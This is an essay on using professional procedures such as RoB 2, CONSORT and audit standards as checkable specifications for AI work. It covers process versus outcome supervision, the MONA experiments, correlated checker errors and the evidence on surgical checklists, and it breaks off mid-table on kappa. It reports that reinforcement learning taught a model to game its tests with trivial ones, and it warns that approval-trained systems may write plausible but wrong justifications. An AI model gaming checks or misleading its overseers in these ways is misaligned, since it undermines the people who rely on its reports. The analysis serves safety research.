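# Existing professional procedures as specifications for AI work that people can check

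## Professional procedures and how they could direct AI work

A codified procedure is a written professional document that sets out how to do, judge or report a piece of work. Examples include clinical guidelines, audit standards, the checklists that medical journals give to authors, and company instructions for handling refunds. People wrote these documents for other people, but AI systems now do some of the same work and could use the documents as specifications. The system would carry out the steps in the document and record each one, and a person would check the records as well as the final answer. How well this works depends on the document as much as on the system, because many professional documents leave out things that a trained person supplies without noticing.

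People are interested in step records because they often can't tell from a final answer whether it is wrong, right by luck, or right because the system did the work. Medical researchers, for example, routinely judge whether missing data may have biased a trial's result, rating the risk as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) published expert ratings of this kind in *ROBOTO2* for 521 trials in children, some of which the experts had produced with a language model's help. The experts chose "low" for 450 of the trials. A program that printed "low" every time, without reading any trial reports, would agree with the experts on 86% of the trials but miss all 70 trials with a worse rating. A correct answer that a system produces without carrying out the prescribed steps is an *ungrounded answer*.

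### Supervising steps and supervising results

*Outcome supervision* means judging or training a system only on its final result, and *process supervision* means judging or training it on the steps it takes. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the distinction in a 2022 statement for Ought, the research organization that built the literature-review assistant Elicit. They wrote that almost none of the statement's ideas were new, and they gave Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato most of the credit for any that were. In their account, outcome-based systems come from end-to-end optimization, in which builders adjust the whole system to improve its final result without requiring the parts to stay meaningful. Process-based systems start from a *decomposition* of the task into smaller steps, each with its own input and output, and people supervise those steps directly.

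A system with separate parts is not necessarily process-based. One of Ought's examples is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks, the "dynamics network", looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to raise the expected reward, so what the dynamics network computes need not correspond to anything a player would recognize as a position on the board. Many systems fall between process-based and outcome-based. A question-answering system might have one part that writes search queries, another that extracts passages and a third that summarizes them, with human demonstrations for each. If the builders then let the first part learn whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers, that part is supervised by outcomes, while the other two are still supervised by process.

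Ought's main example of a good process is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer first clarifies the question (what kind of iron, what benefit) and searches for candidate papers. For each paper, the reviewer checks whether it covers a similar question in similar people, whether it is a randomized trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. The reviewer excludes papers that fail any of these checks and synthesizes the rest. If none remain, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again. A second person can inspect most of this one step at a time. For example, if the reviewer excluded a paper for not being a randomized trial, the second person can check that decision in a minute.

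Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that this was "far from a great process", and the line about risk of bias shows why. A reader who finds "risk of bias: acceptable" in the record cannot tell how anyone arrived at that answer. Cochrane, the international organization for systematic reviews in medicine, already publishes a tool that replaces this one question with 22 smaller ones. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the word "recipes" for programs that describe how to break down a task. Professional bodies have been writing something close to recipes for decades, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

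### Five kinds of procedure

These documents differ a good deal in what they fix, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

A *reporting standard* is a list of what a report must disclose. The best known is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, first published in 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. Item 17a, for instance, covers who generated the random allocation sequence and by what method. The statement says that the list contains no recommendations for designing, conducting or analysing trials and that nobody should use it to grade a trial's quality. PRISMA is the equivalent standard for systematic reviews, which collect and synthesize all the studies on a question by explicit methods. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues,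 2021) has 27 items and the same disclaimer, and the extension for reviews about children (PRISMA, 2026) still builds on those items. Item 8 of the 2020 statement requires reviews to report how many reviewers screened each record, whether they worked independently, and what automation they used. A review in which an AI system screened ten thousand abstracts once, and nobody checked its decisions, would satisfy item 8 as long as the report disclosed this.

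An *appraisal tool* is a fixed set of questions for judging the quality of a finished piece of work, with a set list of permitted answers and rules for combining the answers into a verdict. Cochrane's tool for assessing bias in trials, RoB 2, is an example.

A *clinical guideline* links findings about a patient to actions. NICE writes guidelines for the health service in England. When a clinician measures a blood pressure between 140/90 and 180/120 mmHg, NICE recommends offering ambulatory monitoring to confirm hypertension. The patient wears a cuff that records blood pressure through the day. If ambulatory monitoring is unsuitable or the patient cannot tolerate it, the clinician offers home monitoring.

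An *audit standard* specifies what evidence an auditor must obtain and who is responsible for obtaining it, but leaves much of the choice of items to the auditor. *AS 2310*, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), governs confirmation, in which the auditor writes to a bank or a customer to ask whether a balance in the client's books is right. The standard, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, requires the auditor to personally select the items, send the requests and receive the replies, and specifies when the auditor must use alternative procedures. Audit checklists list such duties as separate items to mark as done.

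A *standard operating procedure* (SOP) is an organization's written instructions for a recurring task, and it specifies which actions to take. An SOP for refunds might read: "Look up the order. If the customer bought the item within 30 days and returned it unopened, refund the card and enter the refund number. Otherwise, pass the case to a supervisor." Two clerks who follow it should handle the same order in the same way, whereas two research teams can satisfy every item of CONSORT even if they ran their trials in very different ways.

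### What a document must supply

To direct a system whose work a person can check, a document has to supply five things:

1. The inputs of each step: which facts or materials it needs and where they come from.
2. The order of the steps and the branches between them.
3. An output for each step. Together with the input and the action, the output makes up the *step record* that a checker inspects.
4. A test for that output, so that a second person can decide whether it is right without redoing the whole task.
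5. A rule for cases the document does not cover, such as stopping, handing over to a person, or using judgement and writing down the reason.

A checker has nothing to examine if a document specifies no outputs. If it specifies outputs but no tests, the checker can confirm only that a step took place. The last item matters more for software than for people, because a confused clerk will usually ask someone, while a language model will usually produce an answer anyway.

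Here is a rough score for one document of each kind.

| Document | Inputs | Order and branches | Output per step | Test of the output | Uncovered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | Partly: assumes the trial's own records | No | Yes: a passage for each item | Partly: shows whether the passage is there | Partly: extensions for other trial designs |
| RoB 2 | Yes: one named result and a list of sources | Yes | Yes: a fixed answer with supporting text | Partly: good for facts, weaker for judgements | Yes: assessors may override, with reasons |
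| NICE on confirming hypertension | Yes: the clinic reading | Yes | Partly: an offer of monitoring, then a diagnosis | Partly: at least two ambulatory readings an hour | Partly: a fallback, but "unsuitable" is for the clinician to decide |
| AS 2310 | Partly: the auditor selects the items | Partly | Yes: requests and replies | Partly: an outside party answers | Yes: alternative procedures |
| Refund SOP (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the order and payment records | Yes: a supervisor decides |

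The refund SOP gets full marks because it is invented and the task is easy. Many real SOPs would do worse. The four published documents are all weak on the test of the output. The professions could tolerate this because they train their members and let them fill in what the document leaves vague. The confirmation standard has an unusual strength here because its evidence is a bank's reply, which neither the client nor the auditor's software wrote, provided the auditor keeps control of the correspondence. Anyone who builds on such documents also has to track editions. For example, the history in NICE's *Update information* includes changes to the hypertension guideline in March 2022, November 2023 and February 2026.

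CONSORT scores worst as a set of instructions, but its items cover most of the facts that an assessor needs for two of RoB 2's five parts. The relevant items are sequence generation and allocation concealment, participants lost from each group and the reasons, baseline characteristics, and the numbers analysed. A reporting standard can therefore supply the inputs for another procedure even though it directs no work itself. However, trial reports often give this information incompletely. The RoB 2 guidance cites a Cochrane review in which 45% of trials in journals that endorse CONSORT adequately reported how the investigators concealed the allocation, against 22% in other journals.

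### RoB 2 and a worked example

*Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) sets out how to assess one numerical result of one trial, such as the difference in pain at twelve weeks. The assessment covers five domains in which bias can arise: the randomization process, deviations from the intended treatments, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, the assessor answers a few "signalling questions" with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". "Yes" normally implies firm evidence and "probably yes" implies a judgement, but both have the same effect on the rating. The assessor justifies the answers in writing beside them, quoting the trial report directly where possible.

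An algorithm then turns the answers in each domain into a proposed rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain rating, and "some concerns" in several domains can make it "high risk". Assessors may override any proposed rating, but *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), Cochrane's handbook chapter on the tool, requires them to justify the change.

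Suppose a trial randomizes 200 people with chronic back pain, 100 to a new drug and 100 to placebo, and compares their pain on a ten-point scale after twelve weeks. The flow diagram in the trial report shows that 88 people in the drug group and 74 in the placebo group had final scores. Of the 12 missing from the drug group, 5 left because of side effects and 7 moved away or lost contact. Of the 26 missing from the placebo group, 18 left because the treatment was not helping and 8 moved away or lost contact. The investigators filled each gap with the person's last recorded score and ran no further analyses. The third domain, on missing outcome data, then goes as follows.

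| Step | Answer and grounds | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Are data available for all, or nearly all, participants? | No. 162 of 200 people have a score, or 81%; for an outcome on a scale, the guidance treats 95% as often sufficient | Add up the flow diagram |
| 3.2 Is there evidence that missing data did not bias the result? | No. Carrying the last score forward does not count as a correction, and the report has no sensitivity analysis | Look up the rule, then search the report for an analysis the system overlooked |
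| 3.3 Could the reason a score is missing depend on its true value? | Yes. People who left because the treatment was not helping were probably in more pain | Find the stated reasons and follow a short inference |
| 3.4 Is it likely that it did? | Yes. The groups lost 12% and 26%, and for different reasons | Confirm the figures, then decide whether they make it "likely" |
| Rating | High risk | Look up the row for no, no, yes, yes |

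Because the domain is rated "high", the proposed overall rating for this result is also "high". Another result from the same trial could be rated differently. For example, if the investigators had complete records of deaths, the assessor would answer "yes" to question 3.1 for that outcome and rate the domain "low" without answering its remaining questions.

A system that has learned that trials with many dropouts tend to get bad ratings might also rate the pain result "high risk", and that rating would be correct. A record of the system's steps lets a checker find some errors even when the rating is right. Suppose the system mistook the 26 missing placebo patients for people who stopped taking their tablets but still gave a final score. Its rating might well be the same, but a checker with the flow diagram would find the error in its answer to the first question.

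The table also shows that some answers depend on judgement more than others. If a broken measuring device had caused all 38 gaps, the answer to question 3.3 would be "no" and the rating "low". If the assessor had answered 3.4 with "probably no", the rating would be "some concerns". The choice between "some concerns" and "high" in this domain therefore depends on how the assessor interprets one word, "likely". The guidance lists five grounds for a "yes", three of which apply to the invented trial (unequal losses, reasons that point to the outcome, and reasons that differ between the groups), but careful assessors could still weigh them differently. The manual for ROBUST-RCT, a rival appraisal tool, explicitly separates facts from judgement by splitting every item into two steps, "evaluate what happened" and "judge risk of bias" (CLARITY, 2025). A checker short of time would do well to confirm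 the facts quickly and spend the remaining time on the judgement.

The last step needs no judgement unless somebody wants to override the result, so ordinary program code can do it. A *rule executor* is code that applies a procedure's decision rules to facts from a model or a person. In ROBOTO2, a language model answers the signalling questions from passages in the trial report, code applies Cochrane's flowcharts, and an expert accepts or changes the answers. This expert review was necessary with the older models that Chintalapati and colleagues tested. The arrangement guarantees that the rating follows from the recorded answers, but not that those answers are correct.

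Even here, the published document must be read with some care. In RoB 2's first domain, on randomization, the table that maps answers to ratings has no row for a trial in which the allocation sequence was not random but was properly concealed, and the groups look balanced. The written criteria just before the table rate such a trial "some concerns". An assessor would read both and hardly notice the gap, but a rule executor programmed from the table alone would have no rating for the trial.

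Of the four questions in the worked example, 3.2 probably takes the most work to check. The other three answers rest on numbers and reasons that the system can quote, so the checker can go straight to them. If the answer to 3.2 is that there is no sensitivity analysis, the system has no passage to quote. To confirm that answer, the checker has to search the article, its supplement and whatever else the investigators published for an analysis that may not exist.

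## The arguments for and against borrowing a procedure

Checking step records takes time, and a developer who already knows the right final answers could grade the system on those alone. Ought gave two reasons to supervise the steps anyway, and both apply much more strongly to some kinds of professional work than to others.

### Why supervise the steps at all

Often nobody knows the outcome, or nobody will know it in time to use it. Ought's examples include policy decisions and the long-term consequences of vaccines. Assessing the risk of bias is an even clearer case, because nobody can rerun the back-pain trial with all 200 people present at week twelve to learn how far the missing scores distorted the result. The experts in ROBOTO2 reached their ratings by following the procedure, so those ratings don't count as outcomes. With refunds, however, the shop usually learns within weeks whether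 the customer got the right amount, so it can supervise that work by results.

Ought's other reason is that training a system to get a high score encourages gaming. Such training favours whatever raises the score, including tricks that only make the work look good. A system whose parts each do something people understand and endorse has no outcome score to raise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a later and more formal version of this idea at Google DeepMind. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests came only from a judgement of the tests themselves, including how useful they were likely to be later.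 The resulting model scored lower on the measured reward but much higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

MONA removes the reward for schemes that need several steps, but a system can still be rewarded for a single misleading step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because the overseer's approval is itself a score. If a developer trained a risk-of-bias system on reviewers' approvals, the system would learn to write justifications that reviewers accept, and some of those would be wrong. MONA makes each possible deception small enough for a person to inspect, but this helps only if the person inspects it properly.

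### What an existing procedure adds

Neither argument requires a professional procedure, since developers could design their own decomposition. Ought tried this and called it *factored cognition*. In the version it described in a 2018 talk, a person receives one question and a few minutes to work on it, and may pass sub-questions to other people, who see only what that person sends them. Any bad result would then have to come through a series of steps that people had endorsed. But Ought also conceded that finding a good decomposition can be much harder than doing the task. Its example was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, which most readers can do at once but would struggle to break into parts.

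AI systems that plan their own work have the same difficulty. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most of the unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to a flawed plan in the first step. The models it tested are now old, and their error rates as planners ranged from under 1% on one dataset to 40% on the hardest. A codified procedure is a plan that a professional body has already written, and years of use have exposed some of its faults. RoB 2, for example, revises an earlier Cochrane tool.

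A profession also has people who know how to check the work. Audit firms and review groups already employ people who do this every day, but nobody has experience checking a newly invented way of dividing up a task. That experience matters because supervising steps takes more expertise than supervising results, as CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, points out. Anyone can measure the power consumption and area of a finished chip, but only a chip designer can say whether an intermediate layout decision was sensible.

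The last advantage is that an existing procedure already makes someone responsible for the work. Under AS 2310, for example, the auditor is personally responsible for the confirmations, and using software as an intermediary does not change that. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a similar division of duties for AI, which he called the *open agency model*. Some systems propose plans, others criticize them, others carry out limited actions within a budget and a schedule, and others monitor the results, while people guide the whole process. Drexler stressed that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an organization can separate the roles and still use its most capable model in each. But a model that fills every role may well miss the same problems when criticizing a plan as it did when proposing it.

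### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. If a system had to answer all 22 of RoB 2's signalling questions and got each one right 99% of the time, it would produce a fully correct record in about 80% of assessments (0.99²²). With the same accuracy, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

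Separate steps also let a reviewer correct individual errors. If the reviewer finds and repairs a share c of the errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ. With c at 80%, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and about 96% of the records are fully correct. This is the best numerical argument for step records, but modest changes in how the reviewer works can undo much of the gain.

| What the reviewer does | Steps still wrong | All 22 steps right |
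|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 80% |
| Repairs 80% of all errors | 0.2% | 96% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, but looks at only 11 of the steps | 0.6% on average | 88% |
| Shares the system's misreading in half of the errors, and repairs 80% of the rest | 0.6% | 88% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, but also spoils 0.5% of the right answers | 0.7% | 86% |

In the last row, the reviewer sees 99 right answers for every wrong one, so even a slight tendency to "correct" good work does a lot of damage.

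The formula is too harsh in one respect, because a wrong step doesn't always affect the overall rating. The missing data in the back-pain trial already make that rating "high", and no mistake in another domain would change it. A correct "low" requires all five domains to be rated low, so the formula is more accurate for trials that should be rated "low".

Errors at different steps are also rarely independent. Suppose 1% of trial reports are so confusing that the system gets every question wrong, and it gets every question right on the others. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but 99% of the records are fully correct, instead of the 80% expected if errors were independent. The bad records are harder to spot, though, because their answers may all agree. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software operations, GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. Independent errors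 would give a 35% success rate for 20 segments in a row, but it completed 72.7% of such chains. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which didn't recheck every intermediate result. Dependence can also lower success rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

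What matters most for the 96% figure is whether the checker's errors overlap with the system's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the calculation for two models that judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates a and b, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

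If two models checking the same claims have error rates of 10% and 5%, they both miss 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and up to 5% when the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of open models. At that correlation, both models would miss 2.1% of false claims, four times as many as with independent errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim.

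Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives that repeated runs of a system are equivalent to at most 1/r independent runs, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.39, that limit is about 2.6.

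Splitting a task into small steps can work very well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between pegs, in over a million moves without a mistake. The system generated one move at a time, chose each move by a vote among several answers, and discarded badly formatted answers because bad formatting often accompanies bad reasoning. But a simple rule determines the right move at every point in that puzzle, while no such rule settles whether missing data are "likely" to have biased a trial. Several runs of one model may share the same bias on such a question.

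### What the text leaves out

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. If professional skill is partly like this, no document contains all of it, and a system that follows the document exactly will lack whatever the writers could not put into words. Studies of surgeons and other experts have since measured how much they omit when they describe their own work.

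This problem is acute for factored cognition. Ought's 2018 talk gave the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up a feel for the subject by solving dozens of easier exercises. The speaker was not sure what could replace that feel when the work is done by a chain of strangers with fifteen minutes each.

The best reply is that checking an answer is easier than stating the rule for reaching it. An assessor who could never write down a complete rule for when missing data are "likely" to cause bias can still recognise a silly answer to question 3.4. Polanyi's point is therefore a stronger objection to doing the work from the text alone than to having an expert check it. But the checker has to be an expert, which makes the checking expensive.

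A related objection is that these documents were written for trained readers. RoB 2's table for the first domain has no row for one combination of answers, and NICE leaves clinicians to decide when ambulatory monitoring is "unsuitable". Language models were trained on a great deal of professional writing and may often fill such gaps the way a trained person would, but their output usually doesn't show where they did so. A rule executor stops when it has no rule to apply, so its programmer learns where the text is incomplete and has to fix each gap only once. This works for missing rows in a table, but not for words like "unsuitable", where the decision was left open on purpose.

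Checkers can lack context too, even if they are experts. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, imagines an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. An auditor who sees only this step can't tell whether it is an excellent idea. Byrnes adds that when approval is the system's only training signal, the auditor has to distinguish the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand that look much like it, not just recognize a reasonable proposal.

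Byrnes was criticizing Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision, in which the system may think for hours in isolation before it proposes each step. A codified procedure avoids much of the difficulty of judging whether a step is a good idea. A reviewer using RoB 2 doesn't have to decide whether to ask about missing data, because Cochrane has already decided that, and the evidence needed to answer the question is in the trial report. But the system can't propose a better question, so borrowed procedures suit routine assessment much better than design or research.

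### Sound steps and wrong answers

A procedure can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every step is done correctly, because the steps may leave out something important. None of RoB 2's 22 questions covers whether the investigators made up the data, so a carefully invented trial could be rated "low" risk of bias. CeSIA describes the same weakness in AI systems that write out their reasoning. If a model overlooks a harmful side effect, its written reasoning contains no bad step for an overseer to object to. Supervising the result as well as the steps can help. A person who reviews the whole case may catch some of these problems, and RoB 2 leaves room for this by allowing overrides. Testing the complete system on cases with known answers can expose others.

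Bhatt and Zitnik trained a model on medical guidelines and described two further difficulties in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026). They call a sequence of conditions, criteria, decisions and actions a *decision flow*. A flow is valid for a patient if each transition agrees with both the guideline and the patient's condition.

Their example is deciding when to use a high-sensitivity troponin test for a patient with chest pain. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The clinician considers how strongly the symptoms suggest a heart attack or a related condition, how high the patient's risk is, and whether the test is indicated. The guidelines from NICE and the Brazilian Society of Cardiology put these considerations in different orders but support the same recommendation. This is an example of *path multiplicity*, in which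 several valid sequences of steps can support the same answer.

*Adherence*, the degree to which a run carried out the prescribed steps, is hard to score when more than one sequence of steps is acceptable. If the scorer has only the NICE sequence as a model, a system that follows the Brazilian one will lose marks for good work. A single organization can avoid this by choosing one guideline and requiring everybody to use it. The records are then easier to check, but a deviation shows only that the system departed from the organization's procedure, not that it made a medical error.

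In the same example, the complete answer goes beyond the final step of both guideline sequences. Bhatt and Zitnik call this the *path–answer gap*, meaning that following a valid procedure does not by itself settle the correct answer for the case. A valid path may end in a diagnostic test or an eligibility criterion when the question was about something else. In another of their examples, a 72-year-old woman has lung cancer that has returned after treatment, and she is too ill to do much for herself. Their model recorded two steps, "relapse" and "poor performance status", and chose the correct option of supportive care, possibly with chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Both steps are right, but they don't rule out another option that offered supportive care alone, so a checker has to go back to the guideline to see why the first option is better.

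So a checker has to check separately whether the path was valid and whether the answer was right, because a system can get either one right without the other. In the ungrounded answers described earlier, only the answer is right. Bhatt and Zitnik built their training method, GUIDER, to reward both valid paths and right answers.

### Human errors, AI errors and ritual

Professional bodies wrote their procedures to prevent the mistakes that people make. Systematic reviewers, for example, often have two people screen each record independently, because if one gets tired or misreads an abstract, the other probably won't make the same mistake. Running the same model twice does not provide this protection, and using two different models provides only some of it, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models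 on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Procedures may also lack a safeguard against mistakes that people seldom make. RoB 2 asks assessors to quote the trial report where possible, but none of its questions covers whether the quotation is real, presumably because human assessors rarely invent quotations. Language models sometimes invent them, but a developer can add a few lines of code that search the report for the quoted words, without changing the rest of the procedure. Similarly, a person can still do the second screening. But each change like this makes the procedure's past record weaker evidence of how it will perform, because people never used it in its new form.

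The objection that procedures can become rituals is harder to answer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often examined an organization's control systems instead of the work itself, and organizations learned to produce records that made them easy to audit. Audits could therefore provide a lot of reassurance based on little knowledge. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually demanded more auditing.

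AI systems could make this worse because they produce records so easily. A completed RoB 2 form used to be weak evidence that somebody had opened the trial report, since the form was hard to fill in convincingly without reading it. A language model can fill in all 22 answers, with plausible reasons, in seconds. Byrnes similarly complains that each step a person reads is the output of a process that nobody saw. He says that calling the sequence of outputs a "process" is "almost a shell game".

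A defender can answer that checking becomes a ritual when checkers look only for whether a record exists. Someone who adds up the numbers in the flow diagram for question 3.1 is testing a claim against a source, and the test works however the system arrived at its number. The same is true of checking a bank's reply in an audit. An organization can also plant known errors and count how many its checkers catch, which gives it a measured value for c in the formula above. This defence is much weaker for answers that rest on judgement, because the checker then has to rely mostly on the written reason, which may have little to do with what produced the answer.

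### Why end-to-end optimization usually wins

Ought conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. It pointed to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced the structured systems that builders started with. In theory, when training can adjust a system's meaningful parts to raise one overall score, the original system is still among the possibilities, so the best available score can't go down and will usually go up. But the parts may end up like MuZero's networks, with no separate meaning for a person to check.

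This argument is about the best system that exists, but finding that system may take more data than anyone has. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) showed that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more examples than training meaningful parts separately. A row of 22 two-way switches illustrates why. If a single light comes on only when every switch is right, a random setting has a 1 in 2²² (about 4.2 million) chance of working, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which switches are wrong. If each switch has its own light, one try shows which switches to flip.

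In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied systems that learn from a fixed collection of recorded runs. They proved that if success requires every step to succeed and the records show only the final outcome, the number of runs needed can double with each added step. If the goal is instead a sum of scores for the separate steps, learning from totals multiplies the data needed by only about the number of steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already argued that learning from final outcomes has no inherent statistical disadvantage when the recorded runs cover the relevant situations well.

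These results are mostly consistent. End-to-end training works better where outcomes are plentiful and partial success earns partial credit. Step labels help most where the task is long, every step has to be right and outcomes are scarce, and a codified procedure can supply those labels. Much professional work falls between these cases. For example, a claims department has thousands of past decisions, and an end-to-end system trained on them might well outperform one that follows the department's manual.

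A system held to a procedure can also miss good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. The *capability cost* of a procedure is the accuracy, time or money lost by holding a system to it. Byrnes thinks this cost could become so high for very advanced AI that the system would achieve nothing significant. He also thought it might be zero or even negative for the models available when he wrote, and he warned that his view rests on particular assumptions about how future AI will work. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that there may be a cost, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because the harm those systems could do was still limited. Experiments with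 business procedures have since measured the cost for ordinary tasks.

If end-to-end systems score higher, people need another reason to keep process-based ones. Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure by having one part evaluate proposed changes and reject any that raised a score but made a component's purpose less clear. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for safety research, asked why the people who maintain such a system would install that evaluator when they are under pressure to improve results. The commenter thought reuse was a better reason to keep separate components. A general vision component, for example, can serve many different robots, which spreads the cost of training it. Similarly, a component that extracts participant numbers from trial reports could serve RoB 2, rival appraisal tools and CONSORT checks.

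Ought also thought that future norms and laws might favour process-based systems, and some such rules already exist in the professions. Under AS 2310, an audit firm couldn't simply replace banks' replies with an end-to-end system's predictions, even if the system spotted false bank balances more reliably than the replies did.

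## How well the procedures work for people

A procedure is a weak specification for a machine if trained people apply it inconsistently or if it doesn't improve their work. Researchers can test some procedures by counting outcomes, such as deaths before and after hospitals adopt a surgical checklist. They can't count how often RoB 2 ratings are right, so for those they mostly measure whether different assessors agree.

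### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team in the operating room confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves. Most items are simple, such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision and counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

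From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In a much larger test, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

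The Ontario result excludes an effect as large as the near-halving in the first study, but the checklist may still have a worthwhile benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since three fifths had outpatient surgery. But the fall was similarly modest among emergency patients, from 4.51% to 4.12%, so low risk doesn't fully explain the small effect.

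Another possible explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. The eight hospitals in the first study each had a local leader, staff training and information about their own weak points. Ontario required no team training, yet its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients whose teams had completed it, although staff may have skipped it in the riskiest cases. In a response published by Longwoods, leaders of the first study's Toronto site objected to the Ontario study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients.

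It is also hard to tell which parts of the checklist reduce complications. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital, the share was 94% both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, it was zero both times, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Although no patient at that second hospital received all six measures, the share of eligible patients who received timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

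Something other than the six measures must explain the improvement at the hospital that was already carrying them out. The checklist also required teams to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, but the researchers could not measure this. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, though the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. The study had no control group, so chance or other changes at the hospitals could also explain the improvement. If some of the benefit comes from people talking to each other, software that ticks off the 19 items will not provide that part.

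When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomized trial had shown that the checklist helped. Haugen and colleagues published one that did in 2015, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps when teams carry it out, but requiring them to use it and to confirm on a form that they did is not enough.

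### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading. If both of them call nearly every trial "low risk", they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the reports. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor assigned ratings at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two assessors.

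Suppose two assessors rate 100 trials as "low" or "high", first in a field where half the trials are bad and then in one where few are.

| | Half the trials bad | Few trials bad |
|---|---|---|
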